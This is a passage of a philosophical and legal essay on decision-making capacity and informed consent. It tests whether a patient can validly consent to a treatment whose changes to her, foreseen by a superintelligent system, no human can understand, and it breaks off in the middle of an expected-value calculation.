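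The ruling separates consent from the ability to understand and weigh the relevant information, but only in deciding what counts as a deprivation of liberty. It doesn't let a person without capacity agree to an operation. Its reasoning would also be hard to extend to Mara. A resident can say whether she is happy in a care home because she already lives there, but Mara has to decide before she has experienced any of the changes. Afterwards she could say whether she was happy, but by then the treatment might have altered what makes her happy.

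### Would Mara pass?

Nobody has any reason to doubt Mara's capacity, so in practice the presumption would probably settle the matter. If a relative challenged her capacity, an English court would first identify the decision, which is whether to have the new treatment, and then ask whether the indescribable changes were among its reasonably foreseeable consequences.

Mara has to understand only the foreseeable consequences of the treatment, but the Act does not specify whose foresight counts. If the standard is what a reasonable human could foresee, she has to understand only that the treatment will change her in substantial ways that she would care about, and she can understand that as well as anyone. If the superintelligence's knowledge counts too, the changes themselves are foreseeable, because the superintelligence does foresee them, and Mara can't understand them.

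*JB* supports the human standard, because no adult of full capacity could envisage the changes either. Mara would also pass under the other reading, since she has no impairment, and calling the normal limits of a human brain an impairment would be very odd. Even a patient with early dementia could pass if she understood everything about the treatment that humans can describe, because her dementia wouldn't be the reason she couldn't understand the rest.

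Ontario's wording gives Mara less protection. If consequences the system foresees count as reasonably foreseeable, she is unable to appreciate some of them, and the statute doesn't specify a cause. She could cite the *Starson* majority, who allowed a finding of incapacity only when a mental disorder was responsible. But they were writing about a psychiatric patient, and a court might not apply the same rule to a healthy one. Under New Jersey's formula, a judge could say that she cannot fully evaluate one of her two options, but seems very unlikely to find her incompetent on that ground.

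### Why she passes

There is a good practical reason to find that Mara has capacity. If she lacked it in England, her doctors could treat her as long as they reasonably believed that this was in her best interests. They would have to consider her wishes and values, and would then face the same choice between better odds and unknown changes, knowing no more about the changes than she does. Taking the decision away from her would gain nothing, and she would have to live with the result.

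This is a reason to leave the decision with Mara, but it doesn't show that she can understand enough to consent. A man who has had a stroke might be unable to grasp that an operation will take away his speech. Like Mara, he can't understand a consequence that matters. English law treats only the man as lacking capacity, which makes sense if the purpose is to decide whether someone else should choose for him, because other people can understand what he can't. It is much less clear why the cause of a patient's inability to understand should affect whether their "yes" releases a surgeon from a duty. If the man can't waive his right because he doesn't understand the consequence, Mara might not be able to waive hers either.

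The limit in *JB* counts somewhat more against premise 2, the claim that a competent person must be able to understand the consequences that matter, because it ties the standard to what ordinary adults can do, however much there is to know. The limit was partly meant to be fair to people with impairments. That reason doesn't help Mara, because a standard nobody could meet would treat everyone alike. The concern for autonomy does apply to her, since such a standard would take the decision away from every adult. But Lord Stephens was considering people who might understand less than others do. Neither he nor Parliament had any reason to decide what should happen when the person proposing the treatment, or the machine, understands a consequence that no patient can.

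## Whether riskier decisions demand more competence

Appelbaum would expect a patient making a life-and-death choice to do better on a capacity test than a patient making a minor choice. Bioethicists call this a risk-relative standard, or a sliding scale. If this standard is right, Mara could be competent to make every ordinary decision in her life but not to choose the new treatment, even though nothing is wrong with her mind.

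### From Drane to *Re T*

In 1982 a US presidential commission on medical ethics wrote that patients may need less capacity to make decisions with minor consequences. *Risk and Capacity* (Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, 2023) describes the debate that followed. Drane proposed three tiers of decision, each with its own standard of competence, under the slogan "The greater the risk, the stricter the standard."

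Buchanan and Brock (1986), in *Deciding for Others*, gave the sliding scale its most influential defense. They point out that the same level of understanding and reasoning may lead to almost no harm in one choice and to disability or death in another, so they think the standard should depend partly on the expected harms and benefits of doing what the patient has chosen. In their view, anyone judging competence has to balance the patient's self-determination against her well-being, and there is hardly any reason to interfere if her well-being is in little danger.

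On this view, a fixed standard looks unattractive. A standard high enough to protect people from disastrous choices also stops many from making trivial decisions they could make safely, while one low enough to allow those decisions protects hardly anyone.

A judge in the English Court of Appeal endorsed the scale in *Re T* (1992). Miss T was 34 weeks pregnant when she was in a road accident, and a few days later she was in the hospital with pneumonia, in severe pain and taking a narcotic painkiller. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, but Miss T had never joined the faith. After some time alone with her mother, she unexpectedly told a nurse that she didn't want a blood transfusion. She asked a doctor about alternatives, and he said that other fluids were available but carried oxygen less well, and that patients like her seldom needed transfusions. She then signed a refusal form that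 nobody had read or explained to her. Her baby was stillborn, she was put on a ventilator, and her father and boyfriend asked a court to allow a transfusion.

The trial judge allowed it, finding that Miss T had been capable of refusing but had not meant her refusal to cover an emergency in which she might die. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision, and Lord Donaldson thought there was also plenty of evidence that she had been in no condition to decide. He wrote that an adult with capacity may refuse treatment for irrational reasons or for none, but that doctors must consider whether the patient's capacity matched the gravity of the decision: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." The court could have dismissed the appeal without this principle, because the trial judge's narrower ground was enough.

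*Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* (2026), a guide for investigators, still teaches the sliding scale. It gives the example of a person who has the capacity to consent to a one-time interview study but not to a randomized trial.

### Ability or evidence

Lord Donaldson also wrote that any doubt about whether a patient has really exercised her right to refuse should count in favor of preserving her life. Unlike the slogan, which concerns how able a patient must be, this remark concerns how sure other people must be that she has exercised that right.

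The difference is easier to see in symbols. Suppose a single number, a, measures a patient's decision-making ability, and r is the risk of her choice. (This is a simplification, since a patient can have one of the four abilities without another.) On the substantive version of the scale, she is competent to make the choice if and only if

a ≥ t(r)

where the threshold t(r) rises with r. On the evidential version, the threshold is a constant, T, and assessors need to be more certain that she meets it as the risk rises. If p is the probability, given their evidence, that a ≥ T, they should treat her as competent if and only if

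p ≥ c(r)

where the required certainty c(r) rises with r.

Suppose a patient's ability is exactly 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the substantive threshold is 40 for choosing between two similar antibiotics and 70 for refusing lifesaving surgery, she is competent only to choose the antibiotic, and learning more about her wouldn't change that. If the threshold is instead fixed at 50, she is competent to make both decisions, but her doctors don't know her exact ability. Suppose they are 80% sure that it is at least 50, and they need to be 60% sure to let her choose the antibiotic and 90% sure to let her refuse the surgery. They won't honor her refusal yet, but further tests might make them sure enough to do so.

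Some clinicians openly use the substantive version. In *Difficult Capacity Cases* (2022), an interview study of psychiatrists who see patients in general hospitals, several described raising the threshold for capacity as the risk rises. In one case, an assessor had found a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing incapable of deciding what to eat. A speech therapist then advised that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist found her capable. Her abilities may not have changed, but because two different people assessed her, it is hard to be sure that the change in risk explains the different findings.

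Philosophers are more divided. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 works arguing for or against risk-relative standards, the earliest from 1984. They counted 22 that support the substantive version (some of which also accept the evidential version), 12 that support only the evidential version, and 7 that support neither. None of the critics attacks the evidential version, so even opponents of the sliding scale mostly seem to think that risk should play some role.

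### Competent to accept but not to refuse

*Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk* (Pugh, 2024) describes Joe, a patient who needs a simple, safe operation to remove an early cancer. Accepting the operation carries little risk, but refusing it could kill him, so the substantive threshold is higher for refusing. If Joe's ability falls between the two thresholds, he is competent to accept the operation but not to refuse it.

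Many critics think this makes no sense. Wicclair finds it odd because Joe has to understand and weigh the consequences of both options, whichever he picks. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, likewise think that deciding for or against a treatment is the same task. Harris calls the asymmetry "palpable nonsense." Cale argues that risk may be a reason to assess someone more carefully, but not to raise the standard, since a standard that depends on outcomes brings in values that have no place in an assessment of ability. Saks raises a similar worry, asking "who is to define harm?" A committed Jehovah's Witness may regard a transfusion as worse than death, so an assessor who calls her refusal the riskier choice has already assumed that death is worse.

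Brock, whom Berens and Kim quote, replies that accepting and refusing must involve different reasoning because they end in different choices. This argument seems weak, since two people can weigh the same facts with the same skill and still disagree because they want different things.

Wilks has a better reply. He thinks that an acrobat of middling skill may be competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. Lawlor (2016), in *Cake or Death?*, explains that the acrobat's skill doesn't drop when someone takes the net away, and Joe's ability needn't drop when he says no. The amount of ability required changes instead. Lawlor complains that critics such as Harris refute only a claim nobody defends, that a person has less ability when he refuses than when he accepts.

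But the acrobat faces two different walks, whereas Joe faces one decision with two options. Lawlor therefore borrows an example from the comedian Eddie Izzard, in which a Church of England inquisition offers people cake or death. Anyone can make that choice, but choosing death by mistake would be much worse than choosing cake by mistake, so Lawlor thinks it makes sense to require more competence of someone who chooses death.

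Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker are not persuaded. Douglas (2022) summarizes their response in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*. They argue that a net makes the acrobat safer without making him more competent, and that intuitions about cases can't explain why risk should matter. They allow that a harder decision might call for more ability, but risk is a poor guide to difficulty, because people often face hard choices between safe options and easy choices between dangerous ones.

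Pugh identifies what seems to be the real flaw in the acrobat example. Being good at walking a tightrope includes getting across unhurt, but a decision can be fully a person's own and still harm them. The ability to decide for oneself therefore doesn't include the ability to decide safely.

Izzard's example is harder to dismiss, but it may support the evidential version instead. Someone who answers "death" has probably misunderstood the question, which is a good reason to check. Lawlor imagines a man who chooses death because he is trying to lose weight and doesn't know what the English word means. Lawlor says this man would not have been competent to choose cake either. It would be fine to give him cake if he asked, but only because it would do no harm.

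Some of this disagreement is about what "competence" means. Berens and Kim found that all nine works that treat competence purely as a matter of a person's abilities reject the substantive version, while 16 of the 17 that also consider outside factors accept it. It is strange for competence to depend on risk if it is a fact about someone's mind, but much less strange if calling someone competent just means that they should have the final say. Wicclair and others object that, under the second meaning, the rule that doctors must respect competent patients' choices gives patients little protection, because a doctor who thinks a choice is too dangerous can declare the patient incompetent to make it.

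*Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (Kim and Berens, 2023) defends the substantive version and compares the mistakes that fixed and risk-sensitive thresholds produce. Because low-risk decisions are much more common than high-risk ones, a threshold that drops when the risk is low will wrongly disqualify fewer competent people overall than a fixed one, although it will let more incompetent people make minor decisions. This is a fair answer to the charge that the scale is paternalistic in general, but it doesn't help a competent patient who loses the right to make the decision that matters most to her.

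### The cost of a mistake

Douglas tries to keep what is plausible in both positions by distinguishing true competence from the test for it. A person is truly competent if she has enough ability for her decision to be autonomous. People can't choose how much ability that takes, but they do choose the test, which might be a particular score on the MacCAT-T. An easier test passes more incompetent people and a harder one fails more competent people, so the right difficulty depends on how bad each mistake would be. Doctors usually offer treatments that are good for their patients, so an incompetent patient who accepts will probably still get what she needs, while one who refuses probably won't. Douglas concludes that the test should be harder to pass for refusals.

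He gives no formula, but one follows if assessors want to keep the expected moral cost as low as possible. Let p be the probability that the patient is competent, L1 the harm of honoring an incompetent choice and L2 the wrong of overriding a competent one. Honoring her choice is a mistake only if she is incompetent, so the expected cost of honoring it is (1 − p)L1. Overriding it is a mistake only if she is competent, so the expected cost of overriding it is pL2. Honoring the choice is better when

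(1 − p)L1 < pL2

which rearranges to

p > L1/(L1 + L2)

Suppose honoring an incompetent refusal of surgery would be nine times as bad as overriding a competent one, so that L1 = 9 and L2 = 1. Doctors should then honor the refusal only if they are more than 90% sure the patient is competent. If they are 80% sure, the expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from honoring it and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from overriding it, so they should override a patient who is probably competent. If the same patient accepts the surgery, L1 might be only 0.1, and doctors need to be just over 9% sure to honor the acceptance. The patient's competence is the same in both cases, so this asymmetry is not the one Harris thought was nonsense.

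The threshold depends only on the ratio of L1 to L2, so the required certainty rises with risk only if L1 grows proportionally faster than L2. Pugh objects that Douglas overlooks how serious it is to override a competent patient, and that this wrong may also grow with the stakes, because a momentous decision matters more to whether someone lives by her own values. If L2 rises to 9 along with L1, the threshold is 0.5, the same as for a minor decision where both are 1.

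Pugh also thinks that giving L1 more weight than L2 puts a patient's welfare ahead of her autonomy, which doctors are not supposed to do. But Douglas doesn't need L1 to be larger. If overriding a competent refusal is twice as bad as honoring an incompetent one, doctors should honor a refusal when they are more than one-third sure that the patient is competent. That is well above the 9% threshold for acceptance, so the two thresholds still differ. Pugh's objection does undermine using a figure like 0.9 without an argument that overriding a competent refusal is so much less serious than honoring an incompetent one.

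Wilks doubts that testing people less carefully really differs from lowering the standard. He says that a teacher who sets an easier exam has lowered the standard for a given grade. Pugh replies that a student who passes an easy exam may not have learned the material, in which case the exam has misclassified him.

### A more careful assessment

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but produces more of the other. Pugh would leave it where it is and require better evidence when a decision is risky. In one of his examples, a man named Elliot agrees to move into a care home and then breaks his leg. In the hospital he says he doesn't want to go back, and the nurses worry that he is depressed and confused. A specialist might establish that he isn't depressed, which could stop the staff from wrongly overriding him. His daughter might report that he has always said the opposite, which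 could stop them from mistaking a passing mood for his settled view.

Thorough assessments take time and money, and they can distress patients or make them doubt themselves. Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, counts the checks and the delays they cause as interference, and thinks people who have shown they are competent should be free from both. These drawbacks explain why Pugh would save the most careful assessments for the riskiest decisions. His proposal is sensible, but it can't replace a rule about how sure assessors must be. After the specialist and the daughter have given their views, the staff may still be only 80% sure that Elliot is competent, and somebody has to decide whether that is enough.

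English courts use the same figure for every decision. Shipsides and colleagues argue that the Mental Capacity Act contains neither the substantive nor the evidential version of the scale, despite Lord Donaldson's remarks in *Re T*. The Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, doubted that serious decisions require greater capacity rather than an ability to understand more information. In 2008 the House of Lords held that there is only one civil standard of proof, however serious the consequences. A court therefore finds that a patient lacks capacity if this is more likely than not, which amounts to treating L1 and L2 as equal in every case.

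Risk can still affect how much effort an assessment takes. Shipsides and colleagues cite a case in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Ukraine because doctors had accepted a man's refusals of lifesaving treatment at face value, although he showed symptoms of a mental disorder.

### Difficulty instead of risk

Wicclair suggests that risky decisions often require more skill because they are more complex, and that the standard of competence should rise with complexity, not risk. Shipsides and colleagues find something similar in the Mental Capacity Act. They imagine two men recovering from head injuries who want to make the same kind of speculative investment, one with a tiny fraction of his savings and the other with nearly all of them. The second man has to understand how a loss would affect his ability to pay for his future care, so he might lack capacity even if his abilities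 are identical to the first man's. The Act also requires the same understanding whether a person accepts or refuses, since they must understand the consequences of deciding either way.

One argument in the literature on the sliding scale is that experimental therapies are a problem for this approach. They are often risky, but much of what a patient would want to know about them isn't known yet. If she must understand the missing information, nobody can give informed consent to an experimental therapy. If she must understand only what is already known, she may need *less* ability than she would to choose among standard treatments, because there is less to learn.

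Mara faces the same dilemma. If the indescribable changes count toward the difficulty of her decision, the decision is impossible for anyone. If they don't, it may be easier than an ordinary decision about chemotherapy, which has a long list of side effects.

Mara's decision could still be hard even though it involves little information. She has to work out how much weight to give a large unknown, which may take more ability than learning a list of side effects. An assessor could look at how well she does this, but he would then be assessing how she copes with not understanding the consequences, which is quite different from the ability that premise 2 requires.

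### The scale at extreme stakes

Parker complains that most defenders of the substantive version say only that higher risks call for a higher standard, without saying what the standards would be. That omission matters if the stakes can keep growing, because human ability has a limit. If the required standard t(r) has no ceiling, then above some level of risk it exceeds that limit and nobody is competent to decide. Wicclair feared that paternalistic assessors would set standards "unattainably high", but without a ceiling, standards would become unattainable at high enough risk even if every assessor were fair-minded.

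Defenders of the scale can add a ceiling. Kim and Berens illustrate their view with a scale of ability from 0 to 100. It has a zone of uncertainty, and anyone above that zone is obviously competent. If the threshold never leaves the zone, Mara passes however much is at stake. (Whether there are risks that even a fully competent person's consent cannot license is a separate question.)

The cost-of-error formula suggests a reason for having a ceiling. L1 is the harm of letting an incompetent person decide when someone else could have. No other human understands the changes better than Mara does, so L1 is close to zero for her. Her doctors should therefore honor her choice even if they have serious doubts about her competence. L1 would be large only if someone, or some system, could choose much better for her.

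The scale may also require more competence to refuse an AI's proposal than to accept it. On the survival figures alone, refusal is the dangerous option for Mara, because she is much more likely to die with the standard treatment. A somewhat less able patient might therefore be competent to accept the new treatment but not to refuse it. If a system predicted a catastrophe for anyone who refused its proposal, refusing could require more competence than most adults have, while accepting would still require little.

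This would be worrying even if the prediction were correct, because the system that made the proposal would also supply the estimate that sets the standard for refusing it. Douglas relies on the claim that doctors are obliged to offer only beneficial treatments and are fairly good at identifying them. A patient who doubts her doctor's estimate can ask another doctor, but no human may be able to check the system's.

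Acceptance would also probably mean little under these conditions. Lawlor points out that a person who may accept but not refuse has no choice, and that if doctors already know they would override a refusal, they deceive her by asking. People who accepted the system's proposal would be agreeing to something that would happen to them anyway.

However, the survival figures leave out the indescribable changes. The system has told Mara that she would care about these changes, but not whether she would welcome them. If they are bad enough, accepting is the more dangerous option. No human can say how risky accepting is overall, and without a value for r, t(r) can't be calculated. An assessor could treat the unknown changes as a grave risk or ignore them, but either way he would be setting the standard himself instead of deriving it from the scale.

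This uncertainty is somewhat less of a problem for the evidential version. If L2 is 1 and L1 could be anything from 0.25 to 9, the threshold is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9. Doctors who are 95% sure that Mara is competent should honor her choice wherever the threshold falls in that range, but they couldn't tell whether to honor the choice of a patient they were only 60% sure about.

But Mara's doctors can be 95% sure that she is competent only if competence is possible for her. If it requires the ability to understand the changes themselves, they already know she lacks it, so p is zero and no further test could raise it. The evidential version affects how sure they must be that she meets the standard, but it can't settle whether the standard includes understanding things that no human can understand.

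## How much a person must understand to give valid consent

Philosophers agree that a person must understand something to give valid consent, but not all accept premise 1 of the argument about Mara, which requires the person to understand the consequences that matter to the decision.

Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, distinguishes two kinds of understanding that valid consent might require. Description understanding is a basic grasp of the action being permitted. Context understanding covers the action's purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives to it. A patient who agrees to a lumbar puncture has description understanding if she knows that a doctor will put a needle into her lower back. She has context understanding if she also knows what the doctor is looking for, that she may get a bad headache afterward, and what other tests she could have.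 Premise 1 requires a good deal of context understanding.

### Substantial understanding and successful communication

Faden and Beauchamp set the most demanding standard. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, they require a patient who authorizes a treatment to have "substantial understanding" of it, which is less than full understanding but includes context. Millum and Bromwich read them as requiring the patient to understand every fact that would sway her decision. Mara fails this test because the indescribable changes would probably sway her if she could understand them.

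Faden and Beauchamp, however, think a patient could autonomously authorize her doctor to make all her medical decisions. It would be odd if Mara could hand over every future decision but couldn't accept a single treatment with unknown effects. One difference is that a doctor who takes over a patient's decisions can usually understand the options, while nobody except the system understands Mara's.

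Miller and Wertheimer (2011) object in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* that this standard can harm the people it is supposed to protect, because it stops research subjects from consenting with less than substantial understanding even when taking part would probably suit their own preferences. Mara might say the same, since she may care far more about surviving than about understanding how.

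Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, treat consent as a kind of communication through which people waive particular obligations. What the doctor tells the patient must be intelligible, relevant, accurate and honest. According to Dougherty, they think consent succeeds only if the patient understands what the doctor has to disclose, including the risks and alternatives. The system is accurate and honest with Mara, but it can't make the changes intelligible to her. It can only make her understand that there will be "substantial changes that you would care about". She might argue that this is specific enough, since Manson and O'Neill accept that consent is never fully specific, but it is much vaguer than anything on an ordinary consent form.

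### Minimal understanding

Sreenivasan, Walker, and Millum and Bromwich require description understanding but not context understanding. In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, Sreenivasan (2007) argues that the standard view wrongly treats an ethical aspiration as a minimum standard and makes investigators entirely responsible for whether participants understand. According to Dougherty, Sreenivasan thinks a participant need only understand what it means to consent and roughly what will happen to her, such as that she will get injections. Walker holds that if it would be wrong for a doctor to do something to a patient without her specific consent, she has to understand that the doctor is going to do it.

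Millum and Bromwich defend their own version in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* with two cases in which a patient, Miguel, consents to join a vaccine trial. In the first, the vaccine has risks that no scientist has discovered. His oncologist tells him about the known risks and adds that there may be others. His consent is valid, because otherwise nobody could validly consent to an experimental drug. In the second, the oncologist knows about one of the further risks and hides it, and his consent is invalid. Since Miguel understands the same things in both cases, Millum and Bromwich conclude that his consent fails in the second because the oncologist controls his decision by withholding a fact, not because of what he fails to understand.

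Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, hold that a researcher must disclose what she knows if she has reason to think it relevant and the participant would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also make it understandable, so a researcher who explains a trial in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish still controls his decision. That researcher could have found an interpreter, but no interpreter could help Mara, so the system doesn't seem to control her decision in this way.

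It is harder to say whether Mara understands what she is permitting. In another of Millum and Bromwich's examples, Vincent agrees to let a doctor put a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures the thin needle used for blood tests, but the doctor uses a much larger one. Millum and Bromwich think his consent covers the larger needle if he took the doctor to mean any medical needle, even if he didn't know needles that large existed, but not if he took her to mean only the thin kind.

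Mara could likewise agree to "whatever the treatment changes" without having a concept of any particular change. But her phrase excludes hardly anything, whereas Vincent knows roughly what counts as a medical needle and would be right to complain if the doctor used another kind.

It is also unclear whether the changes are risks of the treatment or part of it. Millum and Bromwich think a patient can agree to an act without knowing its risks because the risks are separate from the act. An infection after surgery is separate in this way. But a surgeon who takes out a patient's appendix and also alters her brain has done two things, and consent to the first doesn't cover the second. Mara's changes are certain and substantial, and they may include alterations that nobody should make to a person without her specific consent. If they do, she lacks some of the description understanding that even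 the minimal theories require for valid consent.

### What research participants understand

A demanding standard would invalidate many consents that people already give. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies of people in clinical trials or their parents or guardians:

| What participants had to know | Share who knew it |
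|---|---|
| They could leave the trial at any time | 75.8% |
| The trial's risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% |
| What a placebo was | 53.3% |
| Chance decided who got which treatment | 52.1% |

They found no improvement over 30 years.

Participants' understanding varies widely between trials. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 questionnaire studies in which the share of participants who understood randomization ranged from 10% to 96%. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, only 7% of participants understood the side effects. Participants may also not realize how little they know. In an Argentine study of rheumatology patients, 51.4% rated their knowledge of their trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high on a test.

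In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a stroke prevention trial. Those who read the real trial's 21-page form answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, although 93% felt well informed. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025) reports that participants answered about 90% of factual questions correctly, but only about 35% could answer a question that required an inference. People who can repeat the facts may therefore still be unable to work out what follows from them.

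These figures probably understate what people understood when they agreed. Nearly all the questionnaires in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review tested what people remembered, in one case up to five years later, and Emanuel and colleagues' readers weren't deciding about their own treatment. But forgetting can't explain all the misunderstanding. Joffe and colleagues surveyed American cancer patients within two weeks of their consent. Millum and Bromwich report that 29% of them wrongly thought researchers had already proved the trial treatment to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% weren't sure.

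If Faden and Beauchamp or Manson and O'Neill are right, many of these people didn't give valid consent. Sreenivasan thinks this counts against the standard view, because accepting it would mean ending many otherwise ethical studies. Millum and Bromwich conclude that few of the consents may have been invalid, since most participants presumably knew that they were agreeing to something and knew what the researchers would do to them.

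Experts seem torn over how much understanding to require. In a study described by Millum and Bromwich, Beskow and Weinfurt asked a panel of experts to list the facts people must understand before they donate samples to a biobank. The panel then learned that a third of potential donors didn't understand everything on the list, even after a second explanation. For several items, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude donors who didn't understand them. This is some evidence that the demanding theories require too much understanding, but giving samples to a biobank is fairly safe, and the same experts might be stricter about brain surgery.

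Mara understands her situation better than many of these participants understood theirs. She knows the odds and the alternative, and she knows that there is something she doesn't know. But most participants could have learned what they were missing, and in Emanuel and colleagues' trial a shorter and plainer form raised the average score to 79.3%. A theory that treats their consent as valid despite their ignorance, because the facts were available to them, may therefore not apply to Mara.

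### The duty to help someone decide

Dougherty thinks all these theories are too simple, because different facts matter to consent for different reasons. He begins with what the person asking for consent owes the person giving it. Under his Facilitative Duty Principle, if X has a duty to help Y decide and Y makes a choice because X neglected that duty, X can't use that choice to justify interfering with Y's body or property. For example, a surgeon who doesn't mention that removing the prostate causes sterility can't appeal to the consent of a patient who would otherwise have refused.

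This duty requires only what someone can reasonably be expected to do. Dougherty imagines a researcher in 1900 who gives a patient a radium enema. Nobody yet knows that radioactivity is dangerous, and the researcher discloses every risk he is aware of. Another researcher gives the same enema in 2000, knows the danger and doesn't mention it. The patients are equally ignorant, but only the second can complain that the researcher failed to help him decide.

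The superintelligence knows the consequences, as the researcher in 2000 did, but it cannot explain them any better than the researcher in 1900 could. The duty requires only reasonable steps, and the system answers every question as well as anyone could, so it has met the duty. If Mara's consent is invalid, it must be for another reason.

Dougherty proposes the Assumed Risk Principle for cases where a patient tries to understand a disclosure and can't. Under this principle, a person can fail to understand some facts and still give valid consent, as long as the other party has properly disclosed them, she has tried to understand them, and she has accepted the risks of not understanding them.

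One objection is that nobody can accept a risk she doesn't know about. A novice diver who has never heard of water pressure, for example, can't accept its dangers. Dougherty replies that people can know that a risk exists, how likely it is and roughly how bad it would be without knowing what it is. A doctor might successfully tell a patient that an operation has a large chance of minor side effects but fail to explain what they are. The patient can take responsibility for that gap in her knowledge.

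### Agreeing to a surprise

Dougherty is less sure that consent requires description understanding. Suppose Taylor asks to do something to Cameron as a surprise, and Cameron agrees. Cameron seems to have consented, but has almost no idea what Taylor will do.

A defender of description understanding can reply that Cameron has a rough idea of the kinds of thing Taylor might do. A punch would be a surprise, but Cameron could fairly complain that they hadn't agreed to it. Dougherty then gives a harder case, in which Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm and Cameron's fingers curl up by themselves, which Cameron never knew was possible. The defender might insist that Cameron couldn't have consented to something so unfamiliar, but that Taylor did nothing wrong because Cameron wanted a new experience. Dougherty tentatively leans toward the defender's view.

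On the second reply, Mara's doctors might still be allowed to treat her because she wants them to, even if nobody can consent to something beyond their concepts. But Cameron wants the new experience itself, whereas Mara wants to survive and is willing to put up with the changes. Taylor's surprise is also harmless. If it had left Cameron unable to use the hand, a general wish for new experiences would hardly have excused it.

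### A refugee with no shared language

Dougherty's strongest case for context understanding is about a refugee trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed. A medic has three options:

- move her now, with a 50% risk of paralyzing her
- wait for engineers who could free her safely, with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills her
- prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush her foot

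They have no language in common. With gestures, the medic manages to ask whether to move her, and she gives a thumbs-up.

The medic has done everything possible to help her decide, and she knows she is agreeing to be moved. Dougherty still thinks her consent is invalid, because she doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. He explains this with the Absolute Position Principle. If X knows that Y made a choice because Y was not in a good enough position to make it, X can't use that choice to justify interfering with Y. How good Y's position must be depends on the choice, but not on whether anyone can improve that position.

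He defends the principle by asking what consent is for. People need protection from what others might do to them, but they also need to be able to waive it so that they can do worthwhile things together. Consent would protect a person badly if it were valid however little she knew, and she would lose valuable opportunities if it required too much knowledge.

Millum and Bromwich could accept that the medic shouldn't rely on the thumbs-up but deny that the refugee's consent is invalid. They discuss Billy, who agrees to let surgeons implant an experimental device in his brain but stares out of the window while a doctor explains the trial. They think he may understand enough to waive his right, but that researchers have a separate duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise. They would probably keep Billy out of the trial because of this duty, not because his consent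 is invalid.

That explanation works better for Billy than for the refugee. Billy's doctor can explain the trial again, but the medic can't explain anything, so a duty to help the refugee decide well gives the medic nothing more to do. The medic has to go by what would be best for her. It seems more natural to say that her thumbs-up didn't waive her right than that it did and the medic should ignore the waiver.

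Dougherty thinks a thumbs-down, by contrast, might make moving her harder to justify, even though she would be just as ignorant. His similar example is someone too drunk to consent to anti-nausea medicine. Staff might be allowed to give it for the person's welfare if the person asks, but it doesn't follow that they may force it on someone who refuses.

This is nearly the reverse of the risk-relative standard, which can demand more of a patient who refuses treatment than of one who accepts it. It also seems right for Mara. She doesn't have to understand the changes to turn down the new treatment and leave her existing protection in place. Even if she can't validly accept the treatment, her refusal should count.

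### Risks of unknown size

The refugee's case limits the Assumed Risk Principle to risks whose size the person roughly knows. Dougherty thinks the refugee could take responsibility for not knowing the nature of the risks if she knew roughly how large they were, but not if she didn't know their size or that they existed.

*Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (2023) describes Horng and Grady's distinction between mistaking a research trial for ordinary treatment and misjudging the size of its risks or benefits. They think the first mistake is always an ethical problem, but the second is a problem only in some cases, depending on the size of the error and the patient's circumstances. For example, badly underestimating the risk of nerve damage to the fingertips is a much more serious mistake for a violinist than for most people.

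On Dougherty's view, then, Mara's lack of concepts isn't enough to invalidate her consent, but on the facts given, she doesn't know enough for it to be valid. She knows the odds of survival, but she has very little idea how large the changes are, because "substantial" sets no upper limit. She also doesn't know whether they are good or bad.

But this gap might be easier to fill than the gap in her concepts. The system might be able to tell her that the changes would be about as bad for her as losing a foot, or about as good as regaining her sight. She still wouldn't know what they were, but she would know their rough size, and Dougherty's principles would probably let her accept them. (Whether she should believe the system is another matter.)

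Without such a comparison, Mara is worse off than the 1900 patient in one respect. The Absolute Position Principle applies only if the person relying on consent knows that the other person is poorly placed to give it. The researcher in 1900 didn't know that his patient was missing something important, so the principle, as Dougherty words it, doesn't stop him from relying on the patient's consent. Mara's doctors know what kind of thing she is missing because the system honestly told them, and this makes it harder for them to rely on her consent.

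### Transformative experiences

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt that anyone could tell Mara how good or bad the changes would be. In *Transformative Experience*, she imagines someone who gets the chance to become a vampire, with eternal youth and a craving for human blood. *Vampire Problems in Pediatric Kidney Transplantation* (2026) explains that such an experience is epistemically transformative, because a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative, because it may change what she cares about most. Paul's realistic examples include becoming a parent and regaining hearing with a cochlear implant.

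*Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (2023) distinguishes ordinary medical uncertainty from uncertainty about what an experience would be like. A patient who knows what could happen, how severe it would be and how likely it is can estimate roughly how good each option is for her. The odds don't help her much if she can't imagine what an outcome would be like.

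Some arithmetic shows what is missing in Mara's case. Suppose dying has a value of 0 and surviving as she is now has a value of 1, and let v be the value to her of surviving with the changes. Leaving aside ordinary side effects, the new treatment has the higher expected value when

0.95v > 0.60

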